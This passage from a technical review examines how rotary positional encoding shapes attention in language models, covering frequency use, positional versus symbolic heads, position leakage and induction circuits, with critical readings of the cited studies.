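Multiples of the standard frequencies come arbitrarily close to every angle. In a long enough text, one can therefore move the target to a position where its key points away from the query. If the target still has the highest logit, one can move another token to a position where its key points towards the query, which gives that token a higher logit than the target.

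The theorem gives no length at which this happens, and it covers only a head with a single pair. For a slow pair, the length could exceed any context the model receives. But with a base of 10,000, the slowest pair makes about two full turns in 128,000 tokens, the context length of Llama 3. Barbero and colleagues suggest that this is why a base of 500,000 helped Llama 3.

A more direct solution is p-RoPE, which stops the slowest pairs from rotating. If the model uses them only for content, removing their rotation should do no harm. To test this, Barbero and colleagues trained models with the Gemma 2B architecture from scratch on English Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instruction data. Each run took 10,000 steps on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The table gives the perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better.

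| Encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| Full rotation, base 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| Full rotation, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| Slowest quarter stopped (p = 0.75) | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Slowest three quarters stopped (p = 0.25) | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| Fastest quarter stopped | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Partial rotary encoding, 75% | 4.4537 | 6.4562 |

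Stopping the slowest quarter of the frequencies did no harm, as Barbero and colleagues expected. The improvement over full rotation is small, about 0.5% on Wikipedia and 0.01% on FlanV2, and the FlanV2 difference could easily be noise. The researchers lacked the resources to test contexts longer than 8,192 tokens, where they expect p-RoPE to help most.

The result for the fastest quarter is harder to explain if fast pairs are essential for position. Without those frequencies, no pair turns by more than about 0.1 radians per token, yet perplexity rose only slightly on FlanV2 and fell slightly on Wikipedia. A previous-token head can still work with the remaining frequencies if its queries and keys have large enough norms, so the model may have compensated this way. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that slow pairs don't need to rotate than that the fastest pairs do.

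### Scoring heads as positional or symbolic

The findings in Gemma suggest that fast frequencies handle position and slow ones handle content. Testing this across many heads requires a measure of whether a head follows positions or tokens. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas et al., 2025) defines both behaviours by what happens to a head's attention when the earlier tokens change places.

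A head acts positionally on an input if the logit at each position stays the same whichever token is there, and symbolically if each token's logit stays the same wherever the token is. A head without positional encoding always acts symbolically. A rotary head acts positionally if all the earlier tokens have the same key.

A head can do both only if it attends uniformly. Let $\delta_{\text{pos}}$ be the change in a position's logit when another token moves there, and $\delta_{\text{sym}}$ the change in a token's logit when it moves elsewhere. Urrutia and colleagues prove that

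$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{logits}) \le \mathrm{mean}(\delta_{\text{pos}}^2) + \mathrm{mean}(\delta_{\text{sym}}^2),$$

where the means cover all rearrangements. To get from the logit of "Mira" at position 5 to that of "Voss" at position 13, one can move "Mira" to position 13 and then replace it with "Voss". If neither step changes the logit much, the two logits must be similar. Since this applies to any two tokens, all the logits must be similar.

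For real models, the researchers replaced this all-or-nothing definition with two scores. They gave each model a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, with lines such as "Alice likes the color Red", and asked about one person. They then swapped two lines and compared the average attention to each of the two positions before and after the swap. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the new pair of averages and the old pair. The symbolic score is the same comparison with the old pair reversed. Swaps between lines with very different attention count more.

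Suppose the two lines receive average weights of 0.06 and 0.01. If swapping the lines leaves the weight at each position unchanged, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is about 0.32. If the weights move with the lines, the scores are reversed. If both lines receive 0.03 before and after the swap, both scores are 1.

In Gemma-2-2B, the scores were negatively correlated across heads, as the theorem suggests. Early-layer heads tended to be positional and late-layer heads symbolic. These labels depend on the input as well as the head. Symbolic behaviour dominated when the question concerned the first line, but positional behaviour gradually took over as the relevant line moved towards the end.

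Urrutia and colleagues also scored each coordinate pair as if it were a separate head. Slow pairs scored as symbolic and moderately fast ones as positional, and some of the fastest scored highly on both. They found similar patterns in two Llama 3.2 models and two Qwen2 models.

Part of this result follows from the encoding. A pair that barely rotates over the whole list gives a token nearly the same logit at every position, so it must score as symbolic whatever the model has learned. The positional scores of faster pairs are more informative, because a pair can score as positional only if its keys are similar across tokens.

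The fastest pairs' high scores on both measures may also come partly from averaging attention over each line of the list. A pair with frequency 1 completes a turn in 6.3 tokens, about the length of one line, so the average can hide large differences in attention within the line. Equal averages show that the pair doesn't favour one line over another, but not that it attends uniformly to individual tokens.

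### Models with one or two frequencies

Scores measured in a trained model can't show whether a head needs a particular frequency. Urrutia and colleagues therefore trained small models with one layer, one head and a single rotary frequency, which they varied. Each sequence had 32 tokens followed by a query. In the index task, the query is a number and the model must return the symbol at that position. In the retrieval task, each token combines a symbol with a number, and the model must return the number paired with the query symbol.

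Models with frequencies near zero failed the index task, and those with the highest frequencies did poorly on retrieval. The researchers prove corresponding theoretical limits: a head that acts symbolically can't solve the index task, and one that acts positionally can't solve retrieval without further processing after attention. On the index task, trained models gave every token nearly the same key and used the query's angle to specify the position. Head 0 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B (both counted from zero) had a similar arrangement at one of its frequencies.

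A third task resembles the second half of induction. The query symbol appears more than once, and the model must return the number from its latest appearance. Each token already combines a symbol with its number, so the model doesn't need a previous-token head, but it must match the symbol and prefer the most recent copy.

Models with one frequency couldn't solve this task. Models with two frequencies could, if one was zero and the other was low enough. In the researchers' construction, the logit is

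$$s_{mn} = v_{\text{query}} \cdot v_n + \cos\big((m-n)\,\theta\big).$$

The unrotated part compares symbols, and the rotating part favours recent tokens. This preference must be small enough that a recent wrong symbol never outscores an older correct one. With 16 symbols spaced evenly around a circle, the nearest wrong symbol scores about 0.92 instead of 1, a gap of 0.08. Over 32 tokens, the cosine of the rotation angle falls by less than this gap only if $\theta$ is below about 0.012.

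With the wrong frequency, accuracy also depended on the answer's position. When the frequency was too low for the index task, accuracy was worst in the middle of the sequence, because an answer there has close competitors on both sides. When the frequency was too high for retrieval, accuracy was best in the middle. The construction behind this result uses a query for which rotation distorts matches least in the middle and most at both ends. Urrutia and colleagues compare the drop in the middle on the index task with reports that language models miss information in the middle of long prompts, but their proof covers only simplified heads with one frequency.

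These experiments provide causal evidence that positional and content tasks need different frequencies. Whether a frequency is fast or slow depends on the distances that matter for the task. The highest frequency tested, about 0.19, makes one turn over the 33-token sequence. A frequency that makes one turn over 8,000 tokens is about 0.0008, which is among the slowest quarter in Gemma 7B.

### Frequencies and distances in the training data

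Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, use this dependence on distance to argue for a different account, in which training selects frequencies to suit the distances at which the data contains relevant information. They point out that a pair with low sensitivity to position still encodes it. A slow pair changes little over a sentence, but it does change over a long document.

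They measure how well a frequency distinguishes a token at distance $r$ from one at distance zero by $1 - \cos(\theta r)$. This measure rises until the pair has turned by half a circle, at $r = \pi/\theta$, and then falls, so that two distances can have the same value. A higher frequency separates nearby positions better but becomes ambiguous sooner. If relevant information lies up to $W$ tokens away, the highest frequency that remains unambiguous over the whole range is

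$$\theta^\star = \frac{\pi}{W}.$$

Wu and colleagues prove that this frequency also gives the greatest average separation among the frequencies that stay unambiguous. The theorem identifies the best frequency by their criterion, but it doesn't cover how a model trains.

Their main test used sequences of 4,096 numbers divided into blocks. The numbers in each block shared a hidden value of +1 or −1, with separate random noise added to each number. The model had two attention layers with one head each and had to output the number 16 places back. The researchers changed only the block length $B$ between models, from 32 to 2,048.

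They then computed the average frequency in the second layer on a logarithmic scale, weighting each pair by its "energy". Longer blocks led to lower frequencies. The best fit of the form $c/B$, where $B$ is the block length, gave $c = 3.02$, close to the predicted $\pi$. Under this fit, the average frequency falls from about 0.094 for blocks of 32 to 0.0015 for blocks of 2,048.

The agreement is impressive, but the task leaves some doubt about what it means. A head that always attended 16 positions back would solve the task exactly at every block length, and with $W = 16$ the theory would predict a frequency of about 0.2 for all of them. The models trained for only 200 steps and may have learned to average numbers from the same block, which recovers the shared value but not the noise. That would explain why the frequency followed the block length instead of the target's offset.

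Wu and colleagues also trained 12-layer language models on iGSM, a set of generated school maths problems, with two, five or ten operations per problem. Problems with more operations are longer, and their solutions depend on text further away. As predicted, models trained on these problems used lower frequencies across their layers. Longer problems also differ in other ways, such as requiring more reasoning, so this experiment isolates distance less well than the one with blocks.

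In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, energy was spread almost evenly across frequencies at random initialisation but was concentrated in the slow ones after training. The pattern was similar for instructions and maths problems, which suggests that it comes from the weights and doesn't depend much on the prompt. However, the energy of a pair is the average of $\lVert q^{(i)}\rVert^2\,\lVert k^{(i)}\rVert^2$, so it has the same weakness as arrow length.

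Both accounts predict that long-distance induction uses slow pairs, but for different reasons. Barbero and colleagues expect this because a match should stay the same at every distance, and Wu and colleagues expect it because the relevant distances cover a wide range. But Wu and colleagues judge a frequency by how well it distinguishes distances, and an induction match should not depend on distance. A frequency of zero would be ideal for comparing tokens, but it is useless by their criterion.

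Wu and colleagues discuss a task closer to induction, in which the model must find a key among many key–value pairs and return its value. If each value directly follows its key, position matters only for linking the two, so the theory predicts that the model will use high frequencies even when the list is long. If the value comes $g$ tokens after the key, the frequency should fall in proportion to $1/g$. This prediction fits the previous-token step of K-composition, but the theory treats the search for the matching key as based on content and doesn't predict which frequencies that search will use.

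### Rotary offset features

A slow pair can also carry both content and position. In *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, Jonasson (2025) studied unusually long query and key arrows in slow pairs. The main example is Phi-1, a small model that rotates only 16 pairs in each head and has a context of 2,048 tokens. In many of its heads, the longest arrows are in pair 12 (counting from zero), which has a frequency of 0.001 and turns less than half a circle over the context.

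To see how such a pair affects attention, Jonasson averages a head's queries and keys over all tokens and calculates the pair's contribution at each offset $p$. If $\psi$ is the anticlockwise angle from the average query to the average key, the contribution is

$$d(p) = \lVert\bar q\rVert\,\lVert\bar k\rVert\cos(\psi - p\,\theta).$$

The paper prints a plus sign in the cosine, but its bounds require a minus sign.

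In one head, pair 12, which rotates slowly, contributes about −35 to the attention score at offset 0. This contribution changes so little over the first 50 tokens that removing it would leave the attention pattern there almost the same. Further away, it becomes more negative. The head's faster pairs nearly realign at some of these distances, and without pair 12 the head would attend to tokens there. Pair 12 therefore lowers the scores of distant tokens and lets the faster pairs pick out nearby ones.

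Jonasson calls a pair like this a rotary offset feature. By his definition, its contribution must stay below its starting value at every offset up to the context length $p_{\max}$. Two bounds follow:

$$\theta < \frac{2\pi}{p_{\max}}, \qquad \psi > \pi + \frac{p_{\max}\,\theta}{2}.$$

The frequency has a limit because a pair that completes a full turn returns to its starting value. The shape of the cosine limits the angle $\psi$, which must be greater than $\pi$ for the contribution to fall at first. The contribution reaches its minimum after the query has turned by $\psi - \pi$ and returns to its starting value after twice that angle, so the total rotation over the context, $p_{\max}\theta$, must be less than $2(\psi - \pi)$. For pair 12 in Phi-1, this means $\psi$ must be greater than about 239 degrees.

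To check the bounds, Jonasson looked in three models for pairs whose average key was longer than 6. About 30% of all pairs were slow enough to meet the frequency limit.

| Model | Pairs with long keys | Share within the frequency limit | Share also within the angle limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 634 | 97% | 88% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,242 | 95% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 640 | 92% | 66% |

If long keys were equally common at every frequency, only about 30% would fall within the frequency limit, so the bound predicts their location well. Many of the long keys that missed the angle limit missed it narrowly, and relaxing it by six degrees raised the last column to 94%, 84% and 84%. But the table doesn't show how many pairs within both limits have short keys, so a pair that meets both limits may still be unlikely to have a long key. The evidence that these pairs suppress distant tokens comes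 from calculations with average vectors, not from removing the pairs in a running model.

The fastest pair in Phi-1 behaves differently. In the heads where its keys are longest, the key is about one radian ahead of the query, which is the angle a previous-token head needs in this pair.

Pair 12 also helps determine the example head's attention sinks, tokens that attract much of the attention whatever their content. Out of more than 800 tokens, only the end-of-text marker and the first line break have keys that give a positive product with the average query. Gemma's apostrophe head separates the start token from ordinary ones in the same way, and its slow pair also meets both of Jonasson's limits. The angle from query to key for ordinary tokens is about 233 degrees, above the minimum of about 227 for a context of 8,000 tokens. The pair that Barbero and colleagues describe as a content channel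 therefore also lowers the scores of ordinary tokens as they get further away.

The p-RoPE results suggest that models don't need this positional effect to predict well. With a context of 8,192 tokens, a rotary offset feature must have a frequency below about 0.0008. With p = 0.75, no rotating pair has a frequency below about 0.001, so none could be such a feature, yet the model's perplexity was at least as good as with full rotation. Its unrotated pairs could still separate the start token from the rest, and its slowest rotating pairs could distinguish distances up to about 2,900 tokens.

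## Does positional information stay out of the residual stream?

Rotary encoding adds no positional information to the residual stream, but a causal model can put it there. The causal mask lets the token at position 20 attend to 20 tokens and the token at position 5 attend to only 5. An attention head can turn this difference into a value in the residual stream that later layers can use.

### Counting tokens with the causal mask

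Take a model with no positional encoding whose texts all begin with a special start token at position 1. Suppose a first-layer head has a query matrix of zeros. All its logits are then zero, so at position $m$ it gives each of the $m$ visible tokens a weight of $1/m$. Suppose also that its value matrix maps the start token to 1 and every other token to 0. The head's output is

$$\frac{1}{m}\cdot 1 + \frac{m-1}{m}\cdot 0 = \frac{1}{m}.$$

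The output matrix writes this number into the residual stream along some direction $u$, so the stream at position $m$ becomes $e_m + u/m$. In the text about Mira Tolland, the number is 0.2 at the first "Mira", 0.167 at "Tolland" and 0.05 at the second "Mira". The second layer computes its values from this stream, so its heads can copy the number from one token to another.

The same head works in a rotary model, because rotating a query of zeros leaves it at zero. It works less well with ALiBi, whose penalty prevents uniform attention. With a slope of 0.5, the start token's weight at position 20 would be about 0.00003.

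The signal is clearest near the start of the text. Its value changes by 0.033 between positions 5 and 6, but by only about one millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001. Many large models store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A single entry containing $1/m$ therefore can't distinguish neighbouring positions beyond a few hundred tokens, though a model could spread the signal over several entries.

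The method also needs the first token to differ from the rest. If a text has no start token and repeats a single token, every value vector in the first layer is the same. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so the residual streams at all positions are identical after this layer and every later one. This is also true with rotary encoding, T5's biases and ALiBi, because they change only the weights of the average. These models can therefore recover position only from differences between tokens, and a start token guarantees at least one difference.

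### Models trained without an encoding

In 2022, Haviv and colleagues reported that causal models without a positional encoding could perform about as well as models with one. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that such models can represent position. Their first theorem shows that, when the input begins with a start token, some choice of weights makes the first layer write each token's absolute position into the residual stream. The layer's MLP can convert $1/m$, where $m$ is the token's position, into $m$ over a limited range, so that neighbouring positions are evenly spaced.

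Their second theorem shows that later layers can then produce logits of the form

$$s_{mn} = f_{\text{content}}(q, k) + f_{\text{offset}}(m-n).$$

For example, a head can attend to the previous token by giving each token the score

$$-(m-n-1)^2 = 2(m-1)\,n - n^2 - (m-1)^2.$$

The last term is the same for every attended token, so it doesn't affect the softmax. The query has to contain $2(m-1)$ and $-1$, and the key has to contain $n$ and $n^2$. An MLP can approximate these values once the residual stream contains the position.

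Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of models with about 107 million parameters to find out which kind of positional encoding a model learns when it isn't given one. The model without an encoding had patterns most like those of the model with T5's biases, and least like those of the models with rotary encodings and absolute embeddings. But the comparison used only the most similar pair of heads in each layer, so it is little evidence about the other heads or how the model computes position.

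*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that an activation of $1/m$ gives weaker positional information than absolute embeddings do. In its theory and experiments, models with absolute embeddings were more powerful than models with no positional encoding.

### Induction with three layers

With absolute embeddings, induction takes two layers, as in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023). Without a positional encoding, a first-layer head has no position vectors to help it find the previous token.

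A uniform head can't replace the previous-token head. In the Mira text, the copied part of the key would be one-fifth "Mira" at position 5 and one-sixth "Mira" at position 6. An induction head that matched "Mira" against these keys would attend more to "Mira" itself than to "Tolland".

Wang and Sato (2025) prove in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* that three layers are enough for induction without a positional encoding. In their construction, the first layer rebuilds the positional information that an encoding would otherwise supply, the second contains the previous-token head, which uses that information, and the third performs the induction step.

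The second layer uses strict causal attention, in which a token can attend to earlier tokens but not to itself. The previous token is then the latest one it can attend to, so a head can pick it out by giving higher logits to later positions.

Standard causal attention also includes the current token, so a head would need either a score that peaks one token back, such as the quadratic score above, or some way to suppress attention to the current token. Wang and Sato built their circuit by hand, so the proof shows that a model without a positional encoding can perform induction this way, but not that training finds this solution.

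### Position in the residual streams of language models

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured how much positional information the residual streams of trained models contain. They averaged the stream at each position over 6,400 texts and subtracted the average over all positions, which left the part of the stream that changes systematically with position. They compared the size of this part with the size of the whole centred stream, on a scale from 0 to 1.

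Averaged over layers, the positional part of the residual stream scored 0.76 and 0.84 on two datasets in GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the stream. It scored about 0.30 in BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, and between 0.07 and 0.21 in Llama 2, which uses rotary encoding. Positional information is therefore present in Llama 2's stream, but it makes up a much smaller share than in GPT-2's.

Some of this pattern could come from the texts, since documents often begin in similar ways. But when Song and Zhong gave BLOOM random tokens, the positional averages kept their smooth, low-dimensional shape. In that model, at least, the pattern doesn't depend on regularities in the text. The averages don't show whether any head uses the positional information.

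### Attention sinks as a source of position

The first token is a useful reference point because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. The softmax therefore gives it a weight of 1 in every head, whatever the encoding, so its residual stream depends only on the token itself. If every text begins with the same start token, the residual stream at that position is the same vector in every text.

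Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, confirmed this for Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Across eight prompts, the first token's residual stream vector did not vary in any layer they measured. It was also about 14 times as long as a typical vector later in the text, which would make it easy for later heads to detect.

A head that attends to this token adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the attention weight. If the start token's logit is $s$ higher than that of every other token, the weight is

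$$A_{m1} = \frac{e^s}{e^s + m - 1}.$$

With $s = 0$, this equals the uniform head's $1/m$. With $s = 5$, the weight is 0.89 at position 20, 0.50 at position 150 and 0.13 at position 1,000. Near position 1,000, the weights at neighbouring positions differ by about 0.0001, roughly 100 times as much as with the uniform head. A moderately strong attention sink could therefore encode position over a longer text. But real logits also vary with the words, which would make this signal noisier.

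In Llama-3.2-1B, the sink follows the start token rather than the first position. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start token to position 9, it received 92% of the attention from later tokens in the strongest head. When they replaced the start token with an uncommon word, that word received less than 5%. A count based on this sink would therefore begin wherever the start token is.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) showed that GPT-2 behaves in the opposite way. In layers 4 to 11, later tokens gave the first position an average of 56% of their attention. Setting the first token's embedding to zero left this almost unchanged, but replacing the first position vector with the second reduced it to under 2%. This attention sink therefore depends on position information that the model already has, so it can't explain where that information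 comes from.

Qwen-2.5-3B has no position vectors or automatic start token, but one head in layer 5 gave about 99% of its attention to the first token. A preference for one offset can't explain this, because the offset to the first token is different for every attending position. A preference for one particular word can't explain it either, because the first token differed between texts. The head's keys must therefore contain some sign that a token is first. The mask can provide this sign because it keeps information from other tokens out of the first token's stream. This is good evidence that attention in a rotary model can depend on absolute position, though only on whether a token comes first.

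### Measuring position leakage

Ruscio and colleagues tried to measure such dependence, called position leakage, for every head. They ran each model on 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens and sampled 4,000 pairs of positions. They first predicted each head's logits from the offset alone, with a separate free value for every offset. They then added the two absolute positions:

$$s_{mn} = f(m-n) + \alpha m + \beta n + \text{error}.$$

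The leakage is the increase in $R^2$, the share of variance explained. It averaged between 1% and 2%, but in individual heads it reached 5% in Llama-3.2-1B, 11% in Qwen-2.5-3B and 24% in Mistral-7B-v0.3. Llama's average was about the same on random tokens, so the leakage doesn't depend on meaningful text.

They attribute leakage to two sources. The first is the denominator of the softmax. Even if a head's logits depend only on the offset, its attention weights are

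$$A_{mn} = \frac{e^{f(m-n)}}{Z_m}, \qquad Z_m = \sum_{d=0}^{m-1} e^{f(d)},$$

and $Z_m$ has one more term at each position. The second source is position information in the residual stream, which enters the queries and keys.

To separate the two, they removed the causal mask, so that every denominator covered the whole text. They attributed the remaining leakage to the residual stream. They also ran one test without the rotation and another with the rotary frequencies shuffled among the coordinate pairs. The table shows the average leakage in each test. The last column gives the share of leakage that remained without the mask, calculated separately for each layer.

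| Model | Unchanged | No mask | No rotation | Shuffled frequencies | Share left without mask, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 0.0413 | 0.0388 | 50–70% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 0.0496 | 0.0370 | 15–30% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 0.0391 | 0.0386 | about 50–90% |

Leakage was highest near the start of the text. In Llama-3.2-3B, it averaged 0.296 for attending positions 1–5, 0.080 for positions 6–12 and 0.032 for positions 13–25. From position 26 on, it was 0.016 or less. Qwen and Mistral showed the same decline. This fits the explanation based on the denominator $Z_m$, which changes fastest early on. With equal logits, $Z_m$ grows fivefold between positions 1 and 5 but only 4% between positions 100 and 104.

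In Llama and Mistral, removing the mask greatly reduced leakage only at the first five positions. In Qwen, it reduced leakage throughout the text.

Removing the rotation doubled or tripled the leakage. Ruscio and colleagues suggest that without the rotation, heads can read position directly from the residual stream. But leakage is a share of the variance, so it can also rise because removing the rotation removes variance that depended on the offset. The shuffling test is also hard to interpret. The researchers say it destroys the dependence on offset alone, but this is true only if the queries and keys are shuffled differently. If both receive the same shuffle, the absolute positions still cancel.

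### Logits, weights and the missing mask

The denominator explanation applies to attention weights, but the leakage measure uses logits, which the model computes before the softmax. Removing the mask can't change any logit in the first layer, because the queries and keys there come directly from the token embeddings. In later layers, it can change logits only by changing the residual stream. If the measure uses logits, both sources of leakage must affect it through the residual stream.

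The layer-by-layer results are therefore puzzling, because all of the first layer's leakage should remain without the mask, but the reported share in Qwen is at most 30% in every layer. This is possibly because the calculation used attention weights or their logarithms instead. The logarithm of a weight includes $-\log Z_m$, which changes with position but would change much less without the mask.

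The percentages in the table are also inconsistent. Without the mask, the average leakage in Mistral falls to 12% of its original value, yet at least about 50% remains in every layer. The overall share is a weighted average of the layer shares, so it can't be lower than all of them. Llama (35%) and Qwen (9%) have the same problem. The figures could come from different samples, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much each source contributes.

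Ruscio and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their attention designs, such as the way Qwen scales its rotary frequencies. But each design is represented by only one model family, so other causes are possible. For example, Qwen has no start token, so the first token's residual stream differs from text to text.

The regression has another problem. One can rewrite its two positional terms as

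$$\alpha m + \beta n = (\alpha+\beta)\,m - \beta\,(m-n).$$

The second part depends only on the offset, so the free function $f$ already covers it. The first part adds the same number to every logit at a given attending position, so the softmax cancels it. A head can therefore show leakage on this measure even if absolute position has no effect on its attention. It can also show leakage because it responds to the identity of the start token, which is always in the same position.

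Removing the mask also changes what the model computes. Every token can now attend to later ones, which never happened in training, and the altered outputs feed into the next layer. Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the division into two sources as approximate. As an indirect check, they note that removing the rotation and shuffling the frequencies had nearly the same effect in every model. This holds for Llama and Mistral but not for Qwen, where leakage rose 3.2-fold in one test and 2.4-fold in the other.

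The missing mask also complicates their test of the first token's role. In Llama-3.2-3B without the mask, they replaced the start token's embedding with that of a random token, and leakage at the first five positions fell about 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. This shows that the start token contributes to the measured leakage. But without the mask, the first token attends to the whole text, so the result doesn't test the normal model's computation, in which the first token's stream depends on that token alone. When the researchers replaced the first token's stream in every layer with an average from the middle of the text, leakage rose by 28%, which they attribute to differences that the replacement introduced between texts.

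They also tried to locate the leakage in Llama-3.2-1B with the mask in place. Removing the direction in the residual stream that best predicts position reduced leakage by only 3%. Disabling the 52 heads that attended most to the sink reduced it by 8%, while disabling 52 random heads reduced it by 17%. The position information therefore doesn't lie along a single direction, and the heads that attend most to the sink don't seem to be its main source.

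### Pointers in a rotary model

Rotary encoding still keeps position vectors out of the first layer's values. But from the second layer on, the values can contain a position that the model has rebuilt, so rotary encoding does not rule out the pointer algorithm.

With the uniform head, a pointer would take three layers. The first layer would write $1/m$ at each position, and the second would copy this number from the first "Mira" to the second "Mira". The third layer would convert the number into a query for the next position and compare that query with the rebuilt positions in the keys. This would be much easier at position 5 than at position 1,000, because neighbouring values of $1/m$ are closer together later in the text.

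A first-layer head could also record the offset indirectly. Suppose it divides its attention between the earlier "Mira" and the start token. Rotation makes the logit for "Mira" change with distance, so the proportions of the two copied vectors depend on the offset. An MLP could in principle turn this mixture into a relative pointer. The signal would be ambiguous if two offsets gave the same proportions, and attention to other words would disturb it.

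K-composition avoids these difficulties because it copies only token identities and takes two layers, so a rotary model has little need for pointers in ordinary induction. Ruscio and colleagues did not link leakage to any particular behaviour, and their results do not show whether trained rotary models use rebuilt positions in this way.

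## Does the encoding determine which circuit a model learns?

An encoding can make a circuit possible, easier to learn, or necessary, and each claim needs different evidence. Building a circuit by hand, as Wendler did with a previous-token head, shows that it is possible. Showing that an encoding makes a circuit easier to learn requires training models with different encodings on the same data. Showing that a circuit is necessary requires blocking it during training and finding that the model fails. Removing it from a trained model isn't enough, because the model might have learned an alternative if the circuit had been blocked from the start.

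*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) examines what transformers that store numbers with finite precision can do in principle. With standard rotary encoding, such a model can look back by a fixed offset only up to a bounded length, which depends on the precision. The standard frequencies never repeat exactly after a whole number of tokens. If they all did, the model could also track patterns such as odd and even positions at any length.

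### Two matrices for each frequency

A rotary head has a separate QK matrix for each offset, so it has 8,192 of them in a context of 8,192 tokens, but they are all linear combinations of a much smaller set of matrices.

To find this set, write each coordinate pair as a complex number, with the first coordinate as the real part and the second as the imaginary part. For pair $t$, combine the two matching rows of $W_Q$ in the same way into one complex row $w_t$, and those of $W_K$ into $u_t$. The query is then the number $w_t x_m$ and the key is $u_t x_n$. Rotating an arrow by $m\theta_t$ means multiplying its number by $e^{\mathrm{i}m\theta_t}$, and the dot product of two arrows is the real part of one number times the complex conjugate of the other. With $\delta = m-n$ for the offset, the pair contributes

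$$\mathrm{Re}\big[e^{\mathrm{i}\delta\theta_t}\; x_m^\top M_t\, x_n\big], \qquad M_t = w_t^\top\, \overline{u_t}.$$

Expanding the exponential and adding up the pairs gives the logit before scaling:

$$\sum_t \Big[\cos(\delta\theta_t)\; x_m^\top\, \mathrm{Re}(M_t)\, x_n \;-\; \sin(\delta\theta_t)\; x_m^\top\, \mathrm{Im}(M_t)\, x_n\Big].$$

A head with 64 pairs therefore has 128 fixed matrices, however long the text is. The offset only sets their proportions.

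*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) uses this decomposition to separate attention to earlier positions from attention to later ones. The cosine is the same for offsets $\delta$ and $-\delta$, while the sine changes sign. So if the offset changes from $\delta$ to $-\delta$ and the two vectors stay the same, any change in their score must come from the imaginary parts.

This matters even though the causal mask hides later tokens. For example, suppose a previous-token head has one rotary pair, with frequency 1, and its key is one radian ahead of its query. The table shows this head's score with and without the sine term.

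| Offset | Full score | Cosine term only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.54 | −0.22 |

Without the sine term, the current token scores highest and the head no longer finds the previous one.

At offset 0, every sine is 0 and every cosine is 1, so the logit depends only on the sum of the real parts. That sum is $W_Q^\top W_K$, the matrix researchers normally inspect. Anyone who studies only this matrix in a rotary model misses the imaginary parts.

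Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much the rotation changes a head's QK matrix:

$$\rho = \operatorname*{mean}_{\delta = 1, 2, 4, 8, \dots} \frac{\lVert W_Q^\top\,(R(\delta) - I)\, W_K \rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K \rVert_F^2}.$$

A head with a low $\rho$ compares tokens in nearly the same way at every distance. In four rotary models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with a lower $\rho$ tended to have higher induction scores (correlations from −0.55 to −0.74). In each model, the ten strongest induction heads were among the 30% of heads with the lowest $\rho$, and in TinyLlama-1.1B they were among the lowest 7%.

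This supports the idea that induction heads match tokens mainly in slow pairs, which had only been inferred from the measurements in Gemma 7B. It doesn't show that a low $\rho$ is specific to induction, since any head that compares content regardless of distance should have one. The measure also counts changes that add the same number to all of a token's logits, even though the softmax cancels them.

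### Previous-token heads in seven models

Li asked whether the weights of previous-token heads differ between encodings. The measure uses the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the QK matrix at offset 0:

$$D = \frac{\sum |\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda|}{\sum |\lambda|}.$$

If the matrix is symmetric, swapping the attending and attended vectors leaves their score unchanged. All the eigenvalues are then real, and $D$ is 0. If the matrix mostly rotates vectors, $D$ is high. Random matrices have an average $D$ of about 0.61, so a high value doesn't by itself mean that a head has learned a rotation.

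For each model, Li took the five heads with the highest previous-token scores and ranked them by $D$ among all the model's heads. The table gives the median percentile of the five, from 0 (lowest $D$) to 1 (highest).

| Model | Encoding | Median percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Absolute | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Absolute | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Absolute | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 0.26 |
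| Pythia-410m | Rotary, 25% of dimensions | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Rotary, 25% of dimensions | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | Rotary, 100% of dimensions | 0.79 |

All three rotary models rank above all four others. There are 35 ways to choose three models out of seven, so the probability of this result by chance is 1/35, or 0.029, the lowest possible with seven models. The separation also held when Li used the top one, three or ten heads, or left out any one model. Head size doesn't explain the separation, because GPT-2 small, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-410m all have heads with 64 dimensions.

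The evidence is still thin. The work is a single-author preprint in which BLOOM is the only model with ALiBi and the rotary models come from only two families. Counting the two Pythia models as one would raise the probability to 1/15, or 0.067. A comparison across all the heads of each model, adjusted for the overall asymmetry of each QK matrix, didn't separate the encodings. In GPT-2 small, $D$ even tends to rise with the previous-token score across all 144 heads, although the five strongest heads have a low $D$.

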